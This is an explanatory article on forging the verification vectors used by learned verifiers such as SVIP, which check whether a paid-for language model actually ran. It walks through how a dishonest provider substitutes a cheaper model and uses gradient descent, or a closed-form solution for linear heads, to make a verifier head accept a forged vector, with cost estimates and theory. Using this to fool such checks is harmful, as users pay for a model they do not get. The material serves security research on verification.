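# Direct vector optimisation attacks on learned verifiers

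## How a learned verifier checks which model was used

Verifiable inference is the problem of establishing which language model ran on someone else's computer. Suppose a user pays for answers from Llama-3.1-70B, an openly published model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output). The computer's operator could instead run Llama-2-7B, which is a tenth of the size, and still send back fluent text. The smaller model needs far less memory and processing, so the operator would keep the money saved on running it.

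Some methods for checking which model was used require the provider to send a short list of numbers along with the text. The check passes if a small trained network on the user's side turns those numbers into an expected answer. A direct vector optimisation attack defeats this check by searching for numbers that produce the expected answer, without running the requested model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both the attack and a defence that makes the expected answer depend on a secret.

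Their setting has a user, a provider and a platform. The user has a prompt but too little hardware to run the model. The provider rents out spare graphics processors. Sun, Li and colleagues have in mind individuals and small companies that sell through markets such as Golem, Akash or Vast.ai and don't have a large firm's reputation to protect. The platform connects users with providers, and loses customers if they stop trusting what they buy. It trains the verifier, which would cost a single user too much, and then largely stays out of individual transactions. The specified model is the one the user asked for, and the substitute model is whatever a dishonest provider runs in its place.

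### What resellers deliver

It is hard to know how often providers cheat, because the evidence is statistical. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which a seller offers one named model) at three resellers of commercial models. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that asks a model a fixed set of questions and finds the nearest match among the models it has on file. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised. Two of the resellers sold a model as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

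On test endpoints where the researchers controlled which model was served, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so measurement error is a poor explanation for eleven failures. The replacements' identities are less certain. The two suspect GPT-5 endpoints were at distances of 20.9 and 23.5 from the GLM reference, while the genuine GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own. A model missing from the file could also have GLM as its nearest match. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, but not as proof.

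In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found wide differences among ten gateways, which are services that resell many vendors' models through one interface. At the worst gateway, a classifier attributed only 13.09% of the replies sold as GPT-5 to that model, compared with 97.09% on the official service. One gateway matched the official figure and several came within a few points, so the problem seems to lie with particular sellers.

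Both audits mostly concern closed commercial models, but a verifier like SVIP needs a model with public parameters, and there is less evidence about those. *DiFR* (2025) compared four public providers of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy, using about half a million output tokens from each. Groq's output stayed close to the local copy's, while output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further. Lower-precision arithmetic could produce such a gap as easily as a different model could.

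### Why the text is weak evidence

The obvious way to check which model was used is to inspect the text it produced. Sun, Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, built on the small language model BERT. They trained it on 90,000 prompts to tell the output of Llama-2-13B from that of six smaller models, and tested it on 10,000 more. It passed 63.9% of the genuine Llama-2-13B texts and 58.9% of the substitutes' texts, so it barely distinguished them.

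That result probably understates how well text can identify the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) told five well-known chat models apart with 97.1% accuracy, and the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with 83.4%. The Qwen2.5 pairing is much like the swap described above. They also used a stronger network, which reached 87.3% accuracy on a set of four models without chat training, compared with 66.0% for BERT.

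The text carries a signal, but the signal weakens as the substitute gets closer to the original. Accuracy dropped to 59.8% across four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. The signal disappeared for quantised copies, which store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers on eight such copies, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the 50% that guessing gives.

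A provider can weaken the signal further by choosing when to swap models. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) let the genuine model answer the first four turns of a conversation and a cheaper model answer the rest. The cheaper model's replies drifted towards the style of the earlier turns. This reduced the rate at which a classifier detected DeepSeek substituted for Claude Sonnet from 97% to 72%. For Claude Haiku, which comes from the same maker as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

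Newer audits avoid much of this problem by collecting many replies. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask for obscure facts on which the genuine model gives a stable answer, right or wrong. They caught all 155 substitutions they staged, with no false alarms in 16 honest trials. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compare a service's answers to simple multiple-choice questions with those of a trusted endpoint, and need 250 requests at a cost of under five US cents. These audits are good for checking a service as a whole, but they do not check individual answers. If a provider swaps models for one request in ten, no single reply is enough to detect the pattern, and TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, needed about 200 replies to detect it with any reliability.

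A provider can also evade the check by recognising test questions and sending only those to the real model. Tian found that a simple word-frequency classifier identified 98% of test questions of several common kinds and mistook 1% of ordinary requests for test questions, but it missed most questions in the style of Fang and colleagues.

Honest differences in how providers run a model also change the text it produces. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found signs that sellers had added hidden instructions at five of nine endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter. A standard statistical test on the text rejected all five, but it was impossible to tell from the text whether the added instructions or a different model caused the rejections.

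### Hidden states, losses and gradients

Checking each request requires evidence from inside the computation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through dozens of layers, and each layer recomputes a token's vector taking into account the tokens before it. These internal vectors are called hidden states. Each has 8,192 entries in Llama-3.1-70B and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. SVIP uses the hidden states of the last layer, from which the model predicts the next token. For a prompt $x$ of $L$ tokens, they form a table with $L$ rows, written $h(x)$.

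A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple curve to the sums. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the wanted output. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as its weight changes. The training method, called gradient descent, moves every weight a small step against its slope, recalculates the slopes, and repeats.

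Gradient descent adjusts millions of weights at once in a real network, but a network with one weight shows how it works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by $w$, the input is 2, the target output is 6, and the loss is $(2w-6)^2$. At $w=1$ the loss is 16 and its slope, $8w-24$, is $-16$. Subtracting one tenth of the slope from $w$ brings $w$ to 2.6 and the loss to 0.64. The next step brings $w$ to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03.

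The same method can also be applied to the input. With the weights $w$ held fixed, the loss has a gradient with respect to the input, which a direct vector optimisation attack follows.

### From stored states to a label

Suppose the provider must return the hidden states along with the text, and the user runs a classifier that separates the specified model's states from those of other models. Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier would be accurate and efficient. However, a provider can defeat it by running the specified model a few times, storing the hidden states, and attaching them to later requests regardless of the prompt, while a small model writes the text. The stored states pass because the specified model did produce them, and the classifier doesn't check whether they came from the current prompt.

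The solution is to make the correct answer depend on the prompt. The user's network has to extract from the states a fact about the prompt that the user can also work out independently, rather than judge where the states came from. Sun, Li and colleagues call this a proxy task, and the fact is the label, $y(x)$. States stored from an unrelated prompt now lead to the wrong label. Another model's states should also fail, even though they contain information about the prompt, because each model arranges that information differently and the network has learned to read only one arrangement. Sun, Li and colleagues present this as an intuition about how networks behave.

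Their example of a label is the set of words in the prompt. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, {a, b, c, d}, and the prompt "abcc". The label has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, 1 if the token occurs in the prompt and 0 if it does not:

$$y(\text{abcc}) = (1, 1, 1, 0).$$

The second "c" doesn't change the label, which records presence, not frequency. Anyone who has the prompt can compute the label immediately, without human annotators or a language model. However, different prompts can share a label. "Cab" also gives (1, 1, 1, 0), so a provider could reuse evidence stored from one prompt for the other. Sun, Li and colleagues built this version with the 100 most frequent tokens in their training data as the vocabulary. That makes collisions rarer, but two prompts that contain the same tokens from this vocabulary still share a label.

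### The simple protocol

Returning whole tables of hidden states would be wasteful. In the SVIP experiments, every prompt was cut or padded to 48 tokens, so the table for Llama-3.1-70B holds 48 × 8,192 = 393,216 numbers per request. The platform therefore trains two small networks. The feature extractor $g$ compresses the table into a single vector, and the head $f$ predicts a label from that vector. With 1,024 entries, the vector takes up about 4 KB and holds 384 times fewer numbers than the table.

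A request then runs as follows. The user sends the prompt $x$. The provider runs the specified model on it, which yields the text and the hidden states $h(x)$, applies the feature extractor, and sends back the text together with the returned vector

$$z = g(h(x)).$$

The user puts $z$ through the head to get $f(z)$, computes $y(x)$ from the prompt, and compares the two. The verification function is

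$$V(x,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(z) = y(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the user accepts when it equals 1. For the prompt "abcc", the head has to output exactly (1, 1, 1, 0), and one wrong entry means rejection.

To make honest vectors pass, the platform trains both networks together, on prompts drawn from a collection $D$ of real conversations. Writing $\theta$ for the weights of $g$ and $\phi$ for the weights of $f$, it looks for

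$$\phi^*, \theta^* = \arg\min_{\phi,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(f_\phi(g_\theta(h_{\text{spec}}(x))),\, y(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $h_{\text{spec}}(x)$ stands for the specified model's hidden states, $\ell$ for the loss, which compares the predicted label with the true one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the prompts. Training finds the weights that make the predicted labels as accurate as possible, on average, when the hidden states come from the specified model. The language model's parameters never change, so the platform can run it once over the training prompts, save the hidden states, and train the small networks on them.

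This formula includes no substitute model and no penalty for a vector that yields the right label without coming from any model. Training rewards success on genuine hidden states. The platform hopes that all other inputs will fail, but it has to test whether they do.

After training, the provider holds $g$, the user holds $f$, and the rule for computing labels is public. With $f$ and the rule, the user can check a response without the specified model or a powerful machine. The provider's extra work is one pass through a small network. In the full protocol, which adds a secret, each side spends less than a hundredth of a second per prompt, while a cryptographic proof for a 13-billion-parameter model takes more than 800 seconds. But the simple version doesn't keep $f$ from providers, and a provider could get it by opening an account as a user.

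### Two kinds of error

The verifier can go wrong in two directions. A false rejection fails an honest provider, and a false acceptance passes a provider who ran another model. The platform wants both to be rare:

$$P(V=0 \mid \text{specified model used}) \le \alpha, \qquad P(V=1 \mid \text{specified model not used}) \le \beta,$$

for small limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that it sets in advance. The literature names these errors inconsistently. Sun, Li and colleagues count an honest run as the positive case, so their "false positive" is a false acceptance. For Cai and colleagues a false positive is an accusation against an honest provider, which is the reverse.

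With Llama-3.1-70B as the specified model and Llama-2-7B as the substitute, the finished protocol had a false rejection rate of 3.13% and a false acceptance rate of 0.81%. This test simulated a dishonest provider using only a simple attack. Llama-2-7B's hidden states are half as wide as the feature extractor requires, so the experimenters multiplied them by a random matrix to reach the required width before applying $g$.

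An error rate of a few per cent per request matters less when a user checks many requests. The user can count the share of requests that pass and call the provider honest if that share exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If an honest provider passes each request with probability $p_1$, the chance of wrongly calling it dishonest after $B$ requests is at most $\exp(-2B(p_1-\tau)^2)$. A bound of the same form applies to the chance of calling a dishonest provider honest. For the pair of Llama models, with 30 requests and a threshold of one half, Sun, Li and colleagues put the chance of calling an honest provider dishonest at $1.7\times10^{-49}$. That figure comes from a normal approximation, which is unreliable so far out in the tail. Direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives about $8\times10^{-17}$, which is still negligible.

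The calculation assumes that requests pass or fail independently, and that a dishonest provider passes each one at the low rate measured for substitute models. This fits a provider who runs the wrong model without trying to fool the verifier. If the provider can instead construct a vector that passes for nearly any prompt, thirty requests produce about thirty passes, and the user wrongly becomes more confident that the provider ran the right model.

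## Forging the returned vector by gradient descent

In the simple protocol, the user's only evidence about which model ran is the returned vector. The head accepts any list of numbers of the right length, so a dishonest provider can ignore the hidden states and look for a list that produces the label. Sun, Li and colleagues define the direct vector optimisation attack as the search for

$$\tilde z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z \in \mathbb{R}^{d}} \ell\big(f_{\phi^*}(\tilde z),\, y(x)\big),$$

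where $\tilde z$ is a candidate vector, $d$ is the number of entries the protocol requires, and $\phi^*$ stands for the head's weights after training. The attacker wants the candidate with the smallest loss.

The platform trained the verifier by adjusting the weights of $g$ and $f$ to minimise the same kind of loss. The attacker keeps these weights fixed and adjusts the vector instead, for one prompt at a time. The attacker's formula includes neither the hidden states nor the feature extractor $g$.

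### What the attacker needs

To compute the label, the attacker needs the prompt, which arrives with the request, and the labelling rule, which is public in the simple protocol. For set-of-words labels, the rule consists of a list of tokens and a tokeniser, the small program that splits text into tokens.

The attacker also needs the head, including its weights, because the search follows the head's gradient. A provider registered as a user would have both.

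Keeping the head secret from providers might not help much. A provider holds $g$, so it could run the specified model honestly on a sample of prompts, label the resulting vectors by the public rule, and train its own head on them. Vectors forged against this copy might also pass the original. Sun, Li and colleagues did not test this attack, since the attacker in their experiment has the real head.

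The attacker never runs the specified model or the feature extractor, and uses no language model to make the vector. The user still expects an answer, so in practice the provider would have a substitute model write one. The quality of the substitute does not affect the check.

### The search

The attacker computes the label $y(x)$, fills a vector with random numbers and puts it through the head. For a set-of-words label, the head produces one number between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary. Rounding these numbers to 0 or 1 gives the predicted label, which is almost certainly wrong at first. The attacker then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector and takes a step against it:

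$$z_{k+1} = z_k - r\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(z_k),\, y(x)\big).$$

Here $z_k$ is the vector after $k$ steps, $r$ is the step size, and $\nabla_z$ is the list of slopes, one per entry of the vector. The attacker repeats the step until the rounded output equals the label.

To find the slopes, the attacker works backwards through the head. Suppose the head has three layers with weight tables $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$. Its last layer produces a score $a_i$ for each label entry, and the logistic function turns the score into an output between 0 and 1:

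$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i}}.$$

A positive score gives an output above one half, which rounds to 1. The usual loss for yes-or-no outputs is the cross-entropy,

$$\ell = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

which is large when an output is confidently wrong. With this loss, the slope for each score is simply the error $p_i - y_i$. The attacker carries these errors back through the layers to the vector:

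$$\nabla_z \ell = W_1^{\top} D_1\, W_2^{\top} D_2\, W_3^{\top}\,(p-y).$$

The symbol $\top$ means that the weights apply in reverse, from a layer's outputs to its inputs, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ hold the slopes of the activation functions between the layers. Ordinary training does nearly all of this calculation too, to find how much each layer's weights contributed to the error. The attacker continues it one layer further, to the input. Standard machine-learning software computes the gradient automatically, so the attack is a short loop of code.

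The attacker can also check the vector before sending it, because it has the same head and label as the user and can compute the verification function itself. If the search fails, the attacker can try again from another random vector or run the specified model for that one prompt.

### An example by hand

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, {a, b, c}, and the prompt "caca". The label is $(1, 0, 1)$, because "b" does not occur. Let the returned vector have three entries, and let the head have a single layer with the weights

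$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first score is then $z_1 + z_3$, the second is $z_2 + z_3$ and the third is $z_1 + z_2$. The attacker cannot set the scores separately, because each entry of the vector affects two of them.

A real attack would start from random numbers, but zeros make the arithmetic easier. At $z = (0, 0, 0)$ all the scores are 0 and all the outputs are 0.5. The errors are

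$$p - y = (-0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5).$$

The slope for each entry of the vector is the sum of the errors in the two scores that entry affects. $z_1$ affects the first and third scores, so its slope is $-0.5 - 0.5 = -1$. For $z_2$ and $z_3$ the two errors cancel, so their slopes are 0. With a step size of 1, the vector becomes $(1, 0, 0)$.

The scores are now 1, 0 and 1. The first and third outputs have risen to 0.73, but the second is still exactly 0.5, so it does not indicate whether "b" occurs. The errors are about $(-0.27, 0.5, -0.27)$, which give slopes of $-0.54$, $0.23$ and $0.23$. The second step raises $z_1$ and lowers the other two entries.

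| Steps taken | Vector | Scores | Outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 2.08 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.73, 0.50, 0.73) | 1.32 |
| 2 | (1.54, −0.23, −0.23) | (1.31, −0.46, 1.31) | (0.79, 0.39, 0.79) | 0.97 |

After two steps the outputs round to $(1, 0, 1)$, which matches the label, so the attacker can send the vector. The loss is still 0.97. A third step would reduce it to 0.75, but the user only looks at the rounded outputs, which would stay the same.

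For a head this small, the attacker could skip gradient descent, choose scores with the right signs and solve three equations for the vector. A head with several layers and nonlinear functions between them has no such simple formula, but gradient descent works on it in the same way.

### The test on Llama-2-13B

Sun, Li and colleagues tried the attack on a working version of the simple protocol, with Llama-2-13B as the specified model and set-of-words labels with 100 entries. The feature extractor was a two-layer transformer, and the head had three layers. They trained the two networks together for eight passes over the training prompts.

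They then attacked 10,000 prompts held out of training. For each prompt, they started from a random vector and took 100 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each entry according to its recent gradients. An attack succeeded only if the head's prediction matched all 100 entries of the label. The attacks succeeded on 99.90% of the prompts and failed on about ten.

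Sun, Li and colleagues don't report how often honest vectors pass the same check in the set-of-words version. Matching 100 entries is hard for an honest provider, who has to send whatever vector $g$ produces. If the head got each entry right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 100 right only about 90% of the time. In the finished protocol, which uses a different kind of label and a more lenient comparison, honest Llama-2-13B vectors passed 95.59% of the time. A forger adjusts the vector until it passes, so forged vectors may well pass more often than honest ones. A user who compared two providers by their pass rates could then prefer the dishonest one.

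The ten or so failures could have come from unlucky starting vectors or from labels that this head can hardly produce. If the starting vectors were the cause, a second attempt would succeed on nearly all of them, and the failure rate would drop from one in a thousand to about one in a million. If the labels were the cause, new starting vectors would not help. The experiment allowed one attempt per prompt, so it does not show which cause was responsible.

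The result also comes from a single verifier. The search only involves the head, so the specified model matters only through the head that the platform trains for it. Heads for other models could be harder to fool, although there is no apparent reason to think that Llama-2-13B's is unusually easy. The size of the vocabulary could matter more. Llama 2's own vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and a label covering all of them would have far more entries than a returned vector of 1,024 numbers. An exact match might then be much harder to find, for honest providers as well as forgers.

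The test also used only set-of-words labels. A label could instead be a single number or a list of continuous numbers, like the 128 that the finished protocol uses. With continuous labels, the user accepts any prediction within a fixed distance of the label, so the attacker only needs to come close. Sun, Li and colleagues expect the attack to work on those labels if the provider can compute them, but they give no success rate.

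The description of the experiment omits the step size, the length of the returned vector, the time each forgery took and how many of the 100 steps the search typically needed. Sun, Li and colleagues first posted the paper in 2024, have revised it several times since, and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in November 2025. In the later versions, this test still covers only one model and one kind of label.

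The experiments also did not measure whether forged vectors resemble honest ones. The search can end at any vector that gives the right label, even one far from any that $g$ would produce. A user could check for such outliers, but the simple protocol does not. An attacker who expected this check could add a loss term that penalises distance from typical honest vectors.

### Training a network to forge

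Direct vector optimisation starts a new search for every prompt. Sun, Li and colleagues describe two other attacks on the simple protocol in which the provider does the optimising in advance. One is to fine-tune the substitute model, that is, to train it further, until its own hidden states lead to the right labels:

$$\min_{M_{\text{alt}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{attack}}}\big[\,\ell\big(f(g(h_{\text{alt}}(x))),\, y(x)\big)\big].$$

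Here $M_{\text{alt}}$ is the substitute model, $h_{\text{alt}}(x)$ is its hidden states, and $D_{\text{attack}}$ is a set of prompts the provider has collected. The attack requires a substitute whose hidden states have the same width as the specified model's, because $g$ accepts only one width, so Llama-2-7B cannot stand in for Llama-3.1-70B.

The other attack avoids this restriction by leaving the substitute unchanged and training an adapter. This is a small network, $a_\mu$ with weights $\mu$, that converts the substitute's hidden states to the required width before they enter $g$:

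$$\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{attack}}}\big[\,\ell\big(f(g(a_\mu(h_{\text{alt}}(x)))),\, y(x)\big)\big].$$

Once the adapter works, each forgery takes a single pass through the adapter and $g$, with no search. The forged vectors also come out of $g$, so they might look more like honest ones than vectors that began as random numbers.

Sun, Li and colleagues give no success rates for either attack. Both attacks need everything direct vector optimisation needs, plus the feature extractor and a set of training prompts. They also have to work on prompts outside that set, whereas direct optimisation handles each prompt as it arrives. A provider that already has the head and the labels has little reason to use them unless direct optimisation is too slow or takes too much compute.

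### The cost of a forgery

Sun, Li and colleagues don't compare the cost of forging a vector with the cost of running the model, but counting arithmetic operations gives a rough estimate. By the rule in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of what attacks on language models cost, a forward pass (one run of a network from input to output) takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For Llama-2-13B and a prompt of 48 tokens, that comes to

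$$2 \times 13\times10^{9} \times 48 \approx 1.25\times10^{12}$$

operations, before the model has written any of its answer.

The cost of the attack depends on the size of the head, which has to be assumed. If the returned vector and the head's inner layers all have 1,024 entries and the label has 100, the head has about 2.2 million weights. Each step of the search takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient. *Risk Under Pressure* considers backward passes that cost two, three or four times as much as a forward pass. Taking the highest of these, 100 steps cost

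$$100 \times (1+4) \times 2 \times 2.2\times10^{6} \approx 2.2\times10^{9}$$

operations. The honest provider's pass over the prompt costs about 570 times as much. Even if the head had ten times as many weights, forging would cost less than 2% of that pass. The full saving is larger, because the honest provider must also generate the answer with the specified model. Each token of the answer costs Llama-2-13B another 26 billion operations, or about twelve forgeries.

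The gap widens as the specified model grows. For Llama-3.1-70B, the pass over the prompt takes about 6.7 trillion operations, while forging takes the same number as before if the head is unchanged. Forging also needs very little memory, and an ordinary laptop could run the search. At two bytes per parameter, Llama-2-13B occupies 26 gigabytes, whereas the assumed head occupies about nine megabytes at four bytes per weight.

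Running time is harder to estimate than the number of operations, because the steps must run one after another and each is too small to use a graphics processor fully. The timings for the finished protocol suggest an upper limit. The user's whole share of the computation, which covers the head and a larger network that computes the label, took 0.0057 seconds per prompt on one NVIDIA L40S processor. If the head alone took all of that time, and each backward pass took four times as long, 100 steps would take just under three seconds, though the real figure is probably far lower.

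The provider can also hide most of the delay by running the search while the substitute model is still generating the answer, since the search requires only the prompt. It can forge vectors for many prompts at once because the searches are independent, and it can reuse a stored forgery for any prompt with the same label.

All of this depends on the gradient passing through only a small network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a gradient-descent attack on a verifier that inspects values inside the language model. In that attack, the gradient has to pass through all of Llama-2-7B. The prompts had at most ten tokens, and each attempt ran for up to 10,000 Adam steps. If a backward pass again counts as four forward passes, an attempt that used every step would take as much compute as 50,000 honest runs of the model on the same prompt.

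## Why an exact match is easy to find

Matching 100 label entries exactly sounds difficult. If every label were equally likely, a random guess would succeed about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, yet 100 steps of gradient descent succeeded on 99.90% of prompts. The search can do this because four conditions hold at once in the simple protocol:

1. The provider may send any vector of the right length.
2. The provider knows the head, including its weights.
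3. The provider can compute the label.
4. Some vector makes the head output that label, and the gradient leads to it.

Removing any of these conditions stops the basic attack. If the provider had to prove that the vector came from running the specified model, a vector found by search would be useless. If the provider could not compute the label, as in the full SVIP protocol, it would have no loss to minimise. Without the head, it would know the target but not how to change the vector to get closer. If no vector produced the label, the search could not find an exact match.

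The platform has little control over whether accepted vectors exist, because honest providers need them too.

### Honest success guarantees a solution

Suppose an honest provider passes the check for a prompt $x$. It sent $g(h_{\text{spec}}(x))$, and the head turned this into the right label, so at least one accepted vector exists for that prompt. Over all prompts,

$$P_x\big(\text{some } z \text{ has } f(z)=y(x)\big)\;\ge\; P_x\big(f(g(h_{\text{spec}}(x)))=y(x)\big)\;\ge\; 1-\alpha,$$

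where $\alpha$ is the platform's limit on false rejections. With a limit of 5%, at least 95% of prompts have an accepted vector. The true share may be higher, since some other vector may work for a prompt on which the honest one fails.

Because the user rounds the outputs, each score only has to fall on the right side of zero. Satisfying these 100 inequalities is much easier for the attacker than hitting 100 exact values. The scores also change continuously with the vector, so the close neighbours of an accepted vector are accepted too.

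The search can find an exact match without driving the loss close to zero. A wrong entry adds at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the cross-entropy loss, so once the total loss is below 0.69, every entry must be right. The match can also occur at a much higher loss. If each of the 100 outputs assigned only 60% probability to the correct value, the loss would be 51, but the label would still match.

### Which labels a linear head can produce

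The argument from honest success covers only prompts on which honest providers pass. For a linear head, which has a single layer, we can determine exactly which labels are reachable.

Let the label have $n$ entries and the returned vector $d$ entries, so that the scores are $a=Wz$ for a table of weights $W$ with $n$ rows. Suppose the rows are independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This requires $n\le d$. The attacker can then pick any scores it likes and calculate a vector that produces them:

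$$z = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}a.$$

Multiplying the vector by $W$ gives back $a$. The attacker sets $a_i=1$ for each token in the prompt and $a_i=-1$ for each other token, and can produce all $2^n$ possible labels this way. In the earlier example with the prompt "caca", the scores $(1,-1,1)$ give the vector $(1.5,-0.5,-0.5)$ without any search. If the head also adds a constant to each score, the attacker first subtracts the constants from $a$.

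With 100 label entries and 1,024 vector entries, the rows would be linearly dependent only by an exact numerical coincidence. When the label has more entries than the vector, the rows must be dependent, and some labels are unreachable. For example, a head on a two-entry vector might compute the three scores $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1+z_2$. If the first two scores are positive, their sum is too, so the label $(1,1,0)$ is impossible. The label $(0,0,1)$ is impossible for the same reason with the signs reversed, and the other six labels are reachable.

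Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, use a formula from 1965 by Thomas Cover to count the reachable labels. If the label has more entries than the vector and any $d$ rows of $W$ are independent, the number is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For $n=3$ and $d=2$ this gives 6 of the 8 label combinations. Adding constants to the scores raises the number to at most 7. Unreachable combinations also occur in networks trained on real data. Grivas and colleagues trained a network to assign 8,921 medical codes to hospital records using 50 features, and found a combination of seven codes that the network could not output for any input.

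Making the label very long cannot put labels out of reach for forgers alone, because an honest provider's vector goes through the same head. With a set-of-words label over all 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 and a returned vector of 1,024 entries, a linear head could reach only about $2^{6500}$ of the $2^{32000}$ labels. However, a prompt of 48 tokens contains at most 48 different ones, so nearly all entries of its label are 0. Grivas and colleagues prove that a linear layer with $2k+1$ inputs can reach every label with up to $k$ ones if its weights meet a certain condition on their determinants, so 97 inputs are enough for 48 tokens.

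The attacker doesn't need gradient descent for a linear head. Grivas and colleagues test whether a label is reachable by solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The solution is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region of accepted vectors. An attacker could send that centre as its forgery, or learn that no usable region exists.

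### Heads with several layers

The head in the SVIP experiment has three layers, and a network of this kind may be unable to produce some labels even when the vector is much longer than the label. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) gives a simple example with two layers. Between the layers is the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the last layer receives no negative numbers. If all the weights leading to one score are positive, that score can never fall below the constant added to it. If the constant is positive too, the head reports the corresponding token as present for every vector, so no vector can produce the half of all labels that mark the token as absent. The same reasoning works for three layers because it only concerns the last one.

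Weights like these make up a non-negligible share of all possible settings. But training would be unlikely to leave a head with them, because the head would fail every honest provider whose prompt lacked the token.

Some designs do guarantee that every output is reachable. Jiang and Haghtalab prove this for any continuous network $q$ that receives a normalised copy of its input and adds its result to the original input:

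$$G(v)=q(\mathrm{LN}(v))+v.$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed size, so $q(\mathrm{LN}(v))$ stays within a fixed bound however large $v$ is. To reach a target $u$, the attacker needs a $v$ that equals $u-q(\mathrm{LN}(v))$. The map $v \mapsto u-q(\mathrm{LN}(v))$ sends a large enough ball into itself, so such a $v$ exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Transformers use blocks of this form throughout. If a platform built its head from such blocks, followed by a linear layer with independent rows, a solution would exist for every label.

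A solution can be hard to find even when it exists, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, but a linear head makes the search easy. The loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest value. Its gradient is $W^{\top}(p-y)$. If the rows of $W$ are independent, the gradient is zero only when every output equals its label entry exactly, which never happens at finite scores. Small enough steps therefore keep lowering the loss towards zero, and every entry is correct once the loss falls below 0.69.

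With several layers the loss is no longer convex, but part of the argument still holds. The gradient has the form $J^{\top}(p-y)$, where $J$ holds the slopes of the 100 scores with respect to the entries of the vector. The search can stall with errors remaining only if the rows of $J$ become dependent. If the vector and the inner layers each have about 1,024 entries, as assumed in the cost estimate above, many units could switch off before the 100 rows had to become dependent. This probably explains why 100 steps were enough, although Sun, Li and colleagues did not examine the search in that detail.

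### What low error rates measure

A verifier that wrongly accepts under 1% of substitutes may seem to leave a forger little chance. But that figure is an average over vectors that come from running substitute models. Writing $Q$ for the distribution of those vectors, the false acceptance rate on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[V(x,z)\big], \qquad\text{while the attacker obtains}\qquad \max_z V(x,z).$$

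The maximum is 1 whenever the head accepts at least one vector. A head can therefore have a false acceptance rate near zero and still accept at least one forged vector for every prompt.

*On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) gives a simple example. A system measures one feature between 0 and 1. All of the legitimate user's samples lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore makes no errors on these samples, but it accepts a random number between 0 and 1 half the time.

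Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in systems that recognise people by face, voice, gait or touchscreen swipes. One system wrongly accepted other people 3% of the time on average, but accepted random vectors up to 78% of the time. In nine of the 16 combinations of trait and classifier they tested, the average acceptance rate for random vectors was higher than the system's ordinary error rate. The classifiers were trained only on data from people, so they had no examples from the rest of the vector space.

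Adding random vectors to the training data as examples to reject mostly solved that problem. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the acceptance rate for random vectors fell below the rate for other people. This would help less against gradient descent. Training can shrink the region of accepted vectors, but the verifier must still accept genuine ones, and gradient descent may still reach that region.

The SVIP tests included a provider that uses no language model and feeds random numbers into the feature extractor in place of hidden states. The finished protocol accepted 1.97% of these attempts for Llama-2-13B and 0.26% for Llama-3.1-70B. These low rates suggest that the protocol catches careless cheating, but this test didn't cover a provider that chooses its vectors to match the label.

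### Why more requests do not help

Sun, Li and colleagues recommend judging a provider by the share of its $B$ requests that pass. Their theorem limits the chance of rejecting an honest provider to $e^{-2B(p_1-\tau)^2}$, as described earlier. For a dishonest provider that passes each check with probability $p_0$, the matching bound is

$$P(\text{dishonest provider accepted})\le e^{-2B(\tau-p_0)^2}.$$

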